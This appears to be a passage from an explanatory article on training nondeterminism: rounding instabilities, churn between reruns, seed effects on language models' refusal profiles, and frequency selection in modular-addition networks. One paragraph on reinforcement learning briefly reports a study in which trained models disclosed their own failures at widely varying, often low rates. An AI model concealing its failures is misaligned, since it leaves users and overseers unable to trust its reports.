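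The language-model measurements are also consistent with rapid early growth that later slows. The distance that Chang and colleagues measured grew by an average of about 9% a step over the first 100 steps. This doesn't establish exponential growth, since a distance proportional to the square of the step number would give nearly the same two values. In a smaller model with 150 million weights, two same-seed reruns were 1.12 apart after 1,250 of 38,157 steps, again relative to the size of the weights, compared with 1.41 for runs with different seeds. The reruns had covered most of the distance between unrelated networks in the first 3% of training, which left little room for further growth. Growth also slowed when Chang and colleagues repeated an existing billion-weight run on different hardware and software. The distance reached 86% of the distance between runs with different seeds by step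 2,500 and 94% by step 35,000.

Exponential growth occurs in some small networks, depending on the learning rate. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) studied a network with 83 weights that classified iris flowers. They trained it on every example at each step, so there was no randomness from batches. After perturbations of up to 10⁻⁸ per weight, the distance between training runs drifted slowly and unevenly at a learning rate of 0.01. At a learning rate of 1, it often grew exponentially at first, with an average Lyapunov exponent of about 0.33, or 39% growth per step. This average excludes starting points for which an exponential curve fitted poorly.

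The higher learning rate put this network at the edge of stability, where the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then fluctuates around that value while the loss continues to fall over the long run. Training remains usable even though the linear approximation predicts runaway growth once the curvature passes 2/η. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) found that networks reached 90% validation accuracy soonest at learning rates where nearly all starting points had positive Lyapunov exponents. Sensitivity to small changes therefore does not necessarily mean that the learning rate was badly chosen.

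Even when a rounding difference grows in the weights, some properties of the trained network can remain predictable. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025), the final overall weight size and largest curvature of a small image classifier trained at the edge of stability varied smoothly with the learning rate, and became erratic only in a separate range of learning rates.

#### Instabilities that stop themselves

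An earlier paper, *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* (2022), proposes a mechanism by which a rounding difference grows quickly at first and then stops growing. Sun, Lao and colleagues changed only the rounding of each update. Ordinary training subtracts ηg from the weights, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. Their version subtracts (η/k) × (kg), where k is an odd number. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but in floating point they can differ in the last bit.

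They trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with six values of k, including k = 1, which is ordinary training. The initial weights, batch order and computation were otherwise the same. For one batch order, the final test accuracy ranged from 92.99% to 93.87%. Across six batch orders, changing k gave an average standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.17 from changing the batch order. Summers and Dinneen had already found that changing one bit in one initial weight had a similar effect. Sun and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 64-bit arithmetic, as expected if higher precision only delays the separation between runs.

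The difference in weights rose rapidly and then leveled off. At a small enough learning rate, it shrank from the start. Sun and colleagues first suspected ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, where a tiny error can switch a neuron's gradient on or off. But a smooth alternative called Swish gave almost the same spread in accuracy, 0.15 points, which rules out the jump as the main cause.

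They then analyzed a network with one convolutional filter, trained on one image. Near the point where Swish switches from nearly off to on, each step multiplies each frequency component of the filter by approximately

1 − η(w + ½aβs²)

where w is the strength of the weight decay, a is the prediction minus the correct label, β sets how sharply Swish switches, and s is the strength of that frequency in the image. This is the factor 1 − ηλ from the linear approximation, with the curvature written out. If the prediction is below the label, a is negative, and the curvature can be negative too unless the weight decay is strong enough.

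The growing filter soon leaves the region around the switching point and can enter one where the same learning rate is stable, which stops the growth. The data may later push the filter back and restart the growth. Sun and colleagues call these instabilities "restrained" because they affect only some weights and only at some steps.

In the one-filter network, with a weight decay of 20, rounding differences did not grow at learning rates below 0.03. Between 0.03 and 0.1 they grew quickly and then leveled off, and above 0.1 the loss exploded. The upper limit of 0.1 is 2/20, the learning rate η at which the curvature from weight decay alone reaches 2/η. Extending the analysis to deeper networks requires further approximations. The ResNet experiments show the same pattern of growth, but they do not establish that this mechanism caused it.

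The linear approximation is therefore useful for short periods and small differences. It explains why a difference can grow and why a lower learning rate can prevent this. It does not predict the final distance between two runs, which depends on how the curvature changes and where the growth stops.

Reinforcement learning can also amplify a rounding difference because the language model trains on text that it generates itself. If the difference changes one token, the model may write a different continuation and then train on different data. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) compared six execution setups for the same training, which differed only in kernel shapes and the order of reductions. The trained models' rate of disclosing their failures ranged from 0.186 to 0.848, while the share of tasks they solved stayed between 0.327 and 0.463. Five repeats of one setup matched bit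 for bit, so the variation came from the differences between setups rather than from run-to-run nondeterminism.

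## How much the finished models differ

Two networks can have very different weights and still behave alike. To judge how much rounding matters, researchers compare the differences between same-seed reruns with the differences between runs that use different seeds. If the two are equally large, rerunning with the same seed but without fixing the order of additions gives a network no closer to the original than a new seed would.

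### Accuracy and churn

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many examples, because accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, not on which examples they occur in. Suppose each classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly. They agree on every image if they make the same ten mistakes, but disagree on 20 if their mistakes are all on different images.

Churn measures the disagreement directly. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, define the churn between two networks f₁ and f₂ as

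C(f₁, f₂) = E[1{f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)}]

1{…} is 1 when the networks give example x different labels and 0 when they agree, and E is the average over the test examples. If the networks' error rates are e₁ and e₂, their churn can be anywhere between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂.

Churn can miss differences too, because it depends only on the final label. Two networks may both label a photograph as a cat, one with near certainty and the other by a narrow margin. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) therefore compares the networks' outputs before a threshold turns them into decisions.

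### Changing one source of randomness at a time

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen measured each source of randomness separately. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs (passes through the training data), reaching about 90% accuracy. For each source with a seed, they trained 100 networks, changing only that seed. The cuDNN library has no seed, so they kept it in deterministic mode during these tests. To test cuDNN itself, they trained 100 networks with identical seeds and deterministic mode off.

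| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average churn | Accuracy gained by averaging two networks' predictions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| cuDNN only | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

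Two same-seed reruns disagreed, on average, on about 1,050 of the 10,000 test images, even though accuracy across the reruns had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points. Using entirely new initial weights raised the number of disagreements by only about 20. The accuracy gains in the last column also indicate that the networks had learned different functions.

The bottom row comes from a separate experiment with deterministic computation. Summers and Dinneen picked one weight in the first layer and moved it to the next number float32 can represent. Such a step could change −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one example, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about 0.1 points. Across 100 such networks, each with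 a different altered weight, the churn was 10.6%.

This experiment suggests that the sources look so similar because any change to the weights sets off the same instability, and the size of the change then has little influence on the result. Combining several sources adds almost nothing, as the row for all four shows.

The pattern held on several other networks. For an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, churn was 20.6% after one-bit changes and 20.7% with all sources active, although each figure comes from only 20 runs. Trained copies of a small language model differed in their most probable next word in 17.7% of cases after one-bit changes and 17.4% with all sources active.

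Simpler problems were less sensitive. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the network classified with 99.14% accuracy, one-bit changes produced a churn of 0.30%, compared with 0.56% for all sources. In a linear model, which has no hidden layers, one-bit changes altered no test predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, and when that layer was fully connected, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

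Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically at first and introduced randomness later. Starting it after 50 of the 500 epochs left the spread in accuracy nearly as large as starting it at once. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kwok and colleagues' finding that a ResNet becomes much more stable within the first 0.5% of training, because their main experiment applied a single perturbation, whereas Summers and Dinneen's randomness continued to the end. Kwok and colleagues also measured loss barriers rather than the spread in accuracy.

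### Deliberate randomness and the tools

Zhuang and colleagues grouped the sources of noise into two kinds. Algorithmic noise is the deliberate randomness controlled by seeds, while implementation noise comes from the hardware and software. They trained networks in TensorFlow with both kinds, with each kind alone, and with neither. The runs with implementation noise alone repeated the same configuration with the same seed. Each setting had ten runs, or five on ImageNet.

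Accuracy varied little in any setting. Across ten combinations of GPU, network and dataset, its standard deviation ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 percentage points with implementation noise alone, and from 0.05 to 0.85 with algorithmic noise alone. Algorithmic noise gave the larger spread in seven of the ten combinations. These comparisons are imprecise because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

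Churn and weight distance separated the two kinds of noise more clearly. To measure distance, the researchers first rescaled each network's list of weights to length one so that overall size would not affect the result. Implementation noise usually produced less churn and a smaller distance than algorithmic noise, though both were substantial. The difference in churn was small for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, at 14.68% with implementation noise alone and 14.89% with algorithmic noise alone. In the ResNets, both kinds of noise together produced about as much churn as either one alone, or only slightly more.

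The network's design also affected how much the results varied. The most variable network was a small one without batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's values using their average and spread across the batch. Adding this step reduced the standard deviation of the network's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 points.

Of the three GPUs, the V100 showed the most churn and the largest weight distance due to implementation noise. It also had the most cores for ordinary arithmetic, 5,120 compared with 3,584 and 3,072 on the others. Zhuang and colleagues attribute its greater noise to this parallelism, but the evidence is weak, because they compared only three GPUs, which also differ in other ways.

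Another of their experiments shows that changing the seed can affect a network through rounding alone. They trained on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which run deterministically, and varied only the order of the data. In one setting, each batch contained all 50,000 training images, so every order would give the same gradient in exact arithmetic. The finished networks still made different predictions, because the order of the images changed the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Some of the variation that researchers attribute to data order may therefore come from rounding.

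In both studies, same-seed reruns could differ substantially. Summers and Dinneen found that on CIFAR-10 they differed by nearly the same amount as runs with different seeds, while Zhuang and colleagues usually found that they differed less. The studies used different software, networks and training schedules, and neither isolated the reason for the discrepancy. Jordan replicated Summers and Dinneen's main finding, but the result depended on how long training lasted. A short run could leave same-seed networks closer together than different-seed networks, because rounding differences take time to grow, while networks with different initial weights are far apart from the start.

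Earlier studies also differ on the effects of the deliberate sources of randomness. Jordan cites work by Bhojanapalli and colleagues in which fixing the initial weights reduced churn but fixing the data order did not, and work by Bouthillier and colleagues in which data order had the larger effect. Different sources therefore don't always have similar effects, and they did not in the image generator that Dufour and colleagues studied.

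### Whether a lucky run is a better model

Jordan argues that when a run of standard image-classification training gets unusually high test accuracy, the network almost always just happens to suit that particular set of test images and isn't better in general. If so, much of the variation in accuracy is harmless, because a user who picks one run at random loses almost nothing on new data. The evidence comes from runs with different seeds, so it applies to same-seed reruns only if they vary in the same way.

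Jordan trained 60,000 nine-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each, using different seeds. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. To see whether the good runs were better in general, Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half were only 0.02% better than the average of all runs on the second half.

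A network's errors on different test images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, about 22.0% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) would have classified both correctly. The actual figure was 21.8%.

Independent coin tosses produce some spread in accuracy even when every network is equally good. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, and n is the number of test images, this spread has variance

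(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-epoch runs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in quality between the models. Jordan subtracted the expected variance from the observed variance, with a slight correction for n, and estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The estimate for ImageNet was 0.034.

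#### Why churn can match the error rate

Jordan derives the spread from a property called class-wise calibration. If repeated runs of a calibrated training procedure label a group of images as cats 35% of the time, about 35% of those images are cats.

With only two classes, let q be the share of runs that label an image positive. Calibration means that a fraction q of such images are truly positive. A randomly chosen run then makes an error on them with probability

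q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The first term covers positive images that the run labels negative, and the second covers the reverse. Two independent runs also disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), because either run can give the positive label while the other gives the negative one. The average churn therefore equals the average error rate. This also holds for more than two classes.

The variance of the error on one image is q(1 − q), which is half the error probability. When the runs hardly differ in quality, the variance of accuracy on n test images is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n. For a two-class task with a 5% error rate and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation of accuracy would be about 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested this prediction on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it closely matched the observed variation.

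Calibration may also help explain the results of Summers and Dinneen on CIFAR-10. Their network had an error rate of about 10%, and every source of nondeterminism produced a churn of between 10.5% and 10.7%. If the runs from each source are calibrated, their churn must be about equal to their error rate, so every source must produce about the same churn. Churn and error rate match less closely elsewhere. Their ImageNet network had an error rate of about 28% and a churn of only 21%.

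#### Exceptions and individual predictions

Some training runs produce better networks than others. Jordan estimated that CIFAR-10 networks trained for four epochs had a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.52 percentage points, about 16 times the figure for 64 epochs. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the spread in test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the estimated variance in true accuracy fivefold.

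Fine-tuning can be unstable as well. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Training the larger model several times and keeping the best run could therefore improve accuracy, but with the smaller model this would mostly select a run that happened to do well on the validation data.

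Finished models can also differ more on test images that are unlike the training images. The accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs varied between runs by 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs and by 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. With that much variation on sketches, 50 runs would typically include two whose accuracy differs by more than one percentage point. Two runs that score about the same on a standard test may therefore perform differently on other kinds of images.

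Even when every run has the same true accuracy, predictions for individual cases can differ between runs. One run may correctly classify the image that 36.2% of networks got right, and the next may misclassify it. Zhuang and colleagues cite medicine as a field where such inconsistency can harm people.

The standard deviation of accuracy for a single class was up to 4 times that of overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and up to 23 times on CIFAR-100. Much of this is because each class has fewer test images. Each CIFAR-10 class contains a tenth of the test set, so if errors were independent, its accuracy would vary about √10, or 3.2, times as much as overall accuracy. For CIFAR-100, it would vary 10 times as much. The observed 23 is well above that, although it is the largest of 100 estimates and accuracy naturally varies more on harder classes.

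The same issue affects their results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where both kinds of noise were active. The false negative rate, the share of positive examples that a network labels negative, varied 4.6 times as much for men as for the whole dataset. Men made up only 5.7% of the positive examples in the training data, and if the test data had similar proportions, group size alone would account for a factor of about 4.2. For older people, accuracy varied up to 3.3 times as much as for the whole dataset, while group size would account for a factor of only about 2.1. The results for older people are better evidence that training noise affects underrepresented groups more than others.

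### Pretraining a language model again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues compared the effects of reruns and new seeds in language models with a billion weights. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models that includes three pretraining seeds for each of 25 datasets. They then post-trained every model in the same way, teaching it to follow instructions and to decline some requests. They did this with two seeds per model, which produced 150 models.

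Every model then answered each of the same 3,212 prompts 20 times. A model's refusal profile lists, for each prompt, the share of its answers that were refusals. The researchers measured how similar two models were by correlating their profiles. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate, even two identical models would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore divided the raw correlation r by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b measure how well each model's profile from one half of its answers agrees with its profile from the other half. After this correction, a value near 1 means the profiles match apart from sampling noise.

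The refusal profiles of two models from the same pretraining run but with different post-training seeds had an average correlation of 0.984. When the pretraining seed also differed, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the pretraining data as well lowered it only to 0.779. Most of the difference therefore came from using a separate pretraining run, but these comparisons do not show whether the new seed was needed to produce it.

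Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from the same seed, on 100 billion tokens each time. The initial weights matched the original's bit for bit, the data order was the same, and dropout was off. The original run used different hardware and software, so only the comparison between the two reruns isolates GPU nondeterminism. The researchers post-trained the original and each rerun with four seeds and averaged the correlations over all the resulting pairs.

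| What the two models have in common | Correlation of refusal profiles |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| Pretraining seed, hardware and software (the two reruns) | 0.851 |
| Pretraining seed only (the original and each rerun) | 0.839 and 0.842 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.814 |

The table covers one dataset, so its first and last values differ slightly from the averages over 25 datasets. Using a new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.171. GPU nondeterminism alone lowered it by 0.134, 78% as much. The correlation between the two reruns was only 0.011 higher than the correlation between the first rerun and the original, and the uncertainty interval for that difference included zero. The experiment therefore detected no additional effect from the change of hardware and software.

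The reruns were much closer to the original on ordinary measures of quality. Their losses on held-out text were 2.649 and 2.652, compared with an average of 2.655 for the three released models trained on the same data. Their average scores on ten benchmarks were 58.1% and 57.8%, compared with 57.9% for the released models. As with accuracy and churn in image classifiers, these averages showed little of how differently the models would respond to individual prompts.

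Chang and colleagues also tested the seed's effect with two partial reruns. One combined the initial weights of the first released model with the data order of a second, and the other did the reverse. The average correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only their initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared only their data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. Sharing one part of the seed therefore did not detectably raise the correlation.

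It is less certain that sharing the whole seed makes models more similar. The three same-seed pairs had an average correlation of 0.844, 0.030 above the average for different seeds. The uncertainty interval for this difference, 0.021 to 0.040, covers only the choice of prompts, not the variation between pretraining runs, which can be as large as the apparent benefit. The partial rerun with the first model's initial weights had a correlation of 0.851 with that model, the same as the two full reruns had with each other. But its correlation with the second model, from which it took only the data order, was also high, at 0.843. The other partial rerun had correlations of only 0.800 and 0.793 with the same two models.

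The evidence for same-seed pretraining comes from one original model and two reruns, so it cannot show how much the effect varies between models, datasets or sizes. It also covers only refusals, and models with different refusal profiles may be more alike in other respects. The automated classifier used to identify refusals missed many of them. Two of the researchers labeled answers from four models by hand and still found closer agreement between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different seeds, but they did not label answers from the reruns.

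Nondeterminism had much less effect during post-training. When Chang and colleagues repeated post-training from the same model with the same seeds, the two refusal profiles had a correlation of 0.997. They later post-trained twelve models again after changing how part of the work was divided among the GPUs. Each new model's weights differed from the earlier version's by about a quarter as much as they did with a new post-training seed, and the average correlation between the refusal profiles was 0.9999. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks are usually more stable than networks at the start of training.

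## Which frequencies a network learns for modular addition

Accuracy, churn and refusal rates measure differences between the outputs of two networks. To compare the computations behind those outputs, researchers need a task whose solution they can read from the weights. Modular addition is a standard example. The network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. If p = 113, then 100 + 20 gives 7. Networks trained from different seeds can solve this task equally well and by the same general method, but with different frequencies.

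### The Fourier solution

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer performs modular addition for p = 113. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using all the training pairs at every step, and tested it on the rest. The network soon fitted the training pairs but took about 10,000 steps to generalize.

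It treats each number as a position on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/p. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the remainder takes care of itself, because adding p to a number moves it k full turns around the circle and back to the same place. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding converts a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), and converts b in the same way, for a few values of k.
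2. The attention heads and the 512 neurons of the hidden layer multiply and combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)
   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b))sin(wₖc)
4. The network adds the results for its different frequencies. The sum is the logit of c, the score that determines how probable the network considers that answer.

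If K is the network's frequency set, and all its frequencies have equal weight, the logit of c is proportional to

Σₖ∈K cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, whatever the value of k. A single frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but the correct answer would barely outscore the closest wrong one. With p = 113, the scores would be 1 and cos(2π/113), or 0.9985. Several frequencies separate right from wrong answers much better because their cosines are rarely all close to 1 at the same wrong answer.

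The frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine wave, so there are 56 distinct frequencies when p = 113. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the network's embedding to measure the strength of each frequency in the weights. Only six were substantial, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When these five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59.

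Other measurements confirmed the choice of the five frequencies. Sines and cosines at these frequencies approximated the neuron-to-logit weights with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size. Cosines of the predicted form accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it. These removals are stronger evidence than the Fourier transform alone, because a frequency can be present in the weights without affecting the answers, as the sixth one in the embedding shows.

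### Why no single frequency is better than another

Nothing about addition modulo 113 favors 14 over 15. To see why, suppose we rename each number x as the remainder when ux is divided by 113, where u is a whole number from 1 to 112. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers get the same new name. Addition still works, since ua + ub = u(a + b).

Now take a trained network and reorder its embeddings and outputs so that it treats each x as the original treated ux. The logit of c becomes

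Σₖ∈K cos(2πk(ua + ub − uc)/p) = Σₖ∈K cos(2π(uk)(a + b − c)/p)

The new network uses the frequency uk wherever the old one used k. Its weights are the same numbers in a different order, and its accuracy over the whole addition table is unchanged. With u = 2, for example, the set {14, 35, 41, 42, 52} becomes {28, 70, 82, 84, 104}. Replacing each k above 56 with 113 − k gives {9, 28, 29, 31, 43}. This set shares no frequency with the original. Trying every u turns one set of five frequencies into 56 different sets.

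Some choice of u turns any given frequency into any other, so no single frequency is better than another. Sets of frequencies can still differ in quality, because renaming changes all the frequencies in a set together. For p = 113, the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} would be a poor choice because all five waves change slowly around the correct answer, so the closest wrong answer scores 4.92 out of 5.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report losses that fit this argument. They constructed networks with 128 neurons for p = 23, which has 11 distinct frequencies, and calculated the loss for every combination of a given number of frequencies. With one frequency, the average loss was 1.64, and the standard deviation across the choices was about 1% of the average. With two, the average fell to 0.60 and the standard deviation rose to 15% of it. With four,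 the average was 0.029 and the standard deviation was more than half of it.

The symmetry is weaker when the modulus is not prime, because u must share no factor with the modulus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks trained on addition modulo 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11. A wave of frequency 33 only separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of frequency 22 only separates numbers by their remainder when divided by 3. No renaming turns these into ordinary frequencies. Networks without attention that learned one of them used substantially fewer neurons for it than for other frequencies.

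For a prime modulus, the task treats all nonzero frequencies alike, so something in the training run must determine which ones the network learns. The usual random initialization favors no frequency on average, but any particular set of initial weights contains more of some waves than of others. The random division into training and test pairs also breaks the symmetry, because renaming the numbers changes the training set. The bias from this division is small at first. A wave such as cos(2πk(a + b)/113) averages exactly zero over the whole table, and its average over a random 30% of the pairs is typically about 0.01 away from zero. Training could still amplify this bias.

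### How a neuron settles on one frequency

He et al. propose a mechanism by which the initial weights determine the outcome. They studied a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has one input weight for every number and one output weight for every possible answer. The neuron adds the input weights for a and b, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by its output weights.

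After training with p = 23, each of the 512 neurons had specialized in one frequency, k. Its input weight for the number j was close to α cos(2πkj/p + φ), and its output weight for the answer j was close to β cos(2πkj/p + ψ). Here α and β are the amplitudes of the two waves, and the phases φ and ψ set where they peak. The output phase was twice the input phase in every neuron.

The doubling makes sense if the activation function squares its input, the case He and colleagues analyze mathematically. Squaring the sum of cos(wₖa + φ) and cos(wₖb + φ) produces, among other terms, cos(wₖ(a + b) + 2φ). If ψ = 2φ, the output wave peaks exactly at the answer a + b. Otherwise, it peaks at a wrong answer.

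Before training, a neuron's random weights contain all the frequencies at once, each with its own sizes and phases. For each frequency, the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far the phases are from matching. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to π for the worst one, ignoring its sign. Early in training, the waves at one frequency change over time t approximately as follows:

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

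dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

The equations for each frequency don't contain the sizes or phases of the others, so each frequency grows independently. A well-aligned wave grows immediately. A misalignment of 60 degrees halves the initial growth rate, and above 90 degrees the wave shrinks until its phases have turned enough to bring the misalignment below 90 degrees. Because larger waves also grow and align faster, an early lead keeps widening. He et al. prove that, with high probability, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate the neuron.

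The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The activation function squares its input.
- Training uses every pair in the table, with nothing held out for testing.
- The weights follow gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- The initial weights are so small that the network gives all answers nearly equal probability, which keeps the neurons from influencing one another.
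- Every frequency in a neuron starts at the same size.

The last assumption removes a second influence present in ordinary training. When He and colleagues let the initial sizes vary, frequencies that started larger also had an advantage. The first assumption is unrealistic too, since they found that training with a squaring activation was often unstable. ReLU behaved similarly in their experiments, except that a neuron that began with one frequency also developed weak waves at some of its multiples, while the original frequency stayed dominant.

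A network trained with weight decay on 75% of the pairs showed grokking. Its neurons first developed a noisy version of the Fourier solution that fitted only the training pairs and their mirror images, such as 5 + 3 for 3 + 5. Weight decay later removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. The competition between frequencies seems to occur even when some data are held out, although the proof doesn't cover this case.

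#### From single neurons to a frequency set

A theory of single neurons doesn't explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on only five of 56 possible frequencies. If each of its 512 neurons had learned a frequency independently, each frequency would have had about nine neurons on average, and the chance that every frequency had at least one would have been above 99%. In the experiments with p = 23, the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. The transformer's neurons all read from the same embedding, so the frequencies they learned were not independent, and weight decay favored solutions with smaller weights.

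*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) studies this wider competition by tracking the frequencies in the embedding. Across many random starts, a frequency was more likely to survive training if its initial signal was large or if it received large gradients at the start. Changing a frequency's initial strength also changed how often it survived. These results again suggest that the initial weights matter, but here they only affect each frequency's probability of surviving, whereas under He and colleagues' theorem they determine the winner in each neuron.

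### Could rounding change the winner?

Two runs with the same seed start from identical weights, so every frequency begins with the same size and misalignment in both. A rounding difference can change which frequency wins in a neuron only if two frequencies are almost tied. He and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens, but their assumptions allow a rough calculation.

Suppose that 56 frequencies compete and that their initial misalignments are independent and spread evenly between 0 and π. The two smallest are then about π/57, or 3 degrees, apart on average. A perturbation of size ε can reverse their order only if the gap between them is smaller than about ε. The probability of such a small gap is approximately

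56ε/π

An ε of 10⁻⁷ is slightly more than the largest relative error from one float32 rounding. At that value, one neuron has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ of being close enough to a tie to change its winner, so about 0.1% of seeds would have such a neuron among their 512.

This estimate treats rounding as a single nudge at the start, but rounding can introduce new differences at every step. If 1,000 nudges of this size pointed in random directions, they would add up to about 32 times one nudge, and the chance for the whole network would rise to about 3%. Precision matters much more than this accumulation. With ε = 0.004, the unit roundoff of bfloat16, the formula gives 7% for each neuron, or about 36 of the 512.

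In float32, then, rounding at the start would rarely change even one neuron's frequency, and one neuron among hundreds would not usually change the frequency set. Two same-seed reruns would end with different sets only if the difference between them grew later in training. The theory largely leaves out such growth, because gradient flow takes infinitely small steps and so cannot overshoot, and the proof covers only the early stage, before the neurons interact. Real training has both larger steps and interacting neurons. The estimate is therefore a reason to doubt that rounding changes the early choice, but it is weak evidence about which frequencies survive to the end.

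### What differs between seeds

Changing the seed changes the initial weights, so the theory predicts a new set of frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues (2023), cited in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026), had already found similar variation in networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups, a task that includes modular addition. The networks built their answers from group representations, which play the role that frequencies play in modular addition. The representations a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied from run to run.

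Comparisons based on a single seed are harder to interpret. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained two networks without attention and one transformer on addition modulo 97, all with seed 0. The two networks without attention used different activation functions but shared two of their five strongest frequencies, 6 and 21. The transformer's five were entirely different. The paper interprets the shared pair as a sign of a common solution, but two random sets of five from 48 frequencies share at least two about 8% of the time. The two networks may also have started from the same initial weights, in which case the selection mechanism would probably produce some shared frequencies.

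#### Clock and pizza

Networks can also differ in how they combine the waves. Sager and colleagues describe two algorithms that Zhong and colleagues (2023) identified and named the clock and the pizza. The clock is the Fourier solution described above, in which the logit at one frequency is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). In the pizza algorithm, the logit is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor depends on the difference between the two inputs. It arises when a network adds the positions of a and b on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The sum points halfway between the two positions, and it is long when the positions are close together and short when they are on opposite sides. For some pairs the factor is almost zero, so the frequency gives hardly any information about the answer, and the network needs other frequencies for those pairs.

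Distance irrelevance distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. It measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near 1 means the difference hardly affects the logit. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network, and they classified networks below 0.6 as pizza. According to Sager and colleagues, changing the architecture, the training settings or the seed can change which algorithm a network learns.

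That variation does not always appear. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, using many optimizers and other learning rules. Every generalizing network they checked had a distance irrelevance above 0.97, and none used the pizza algorithm.

#### The same method with different logits

Even so, networks that Sager and colleagues trained on the same pairs, with seeds that changed only the initial weights, differed substantially. The logits of two such networks, compared over all inputs and answers, had an average correlation of 0.446, although both networks answered nearly every test question correctly.

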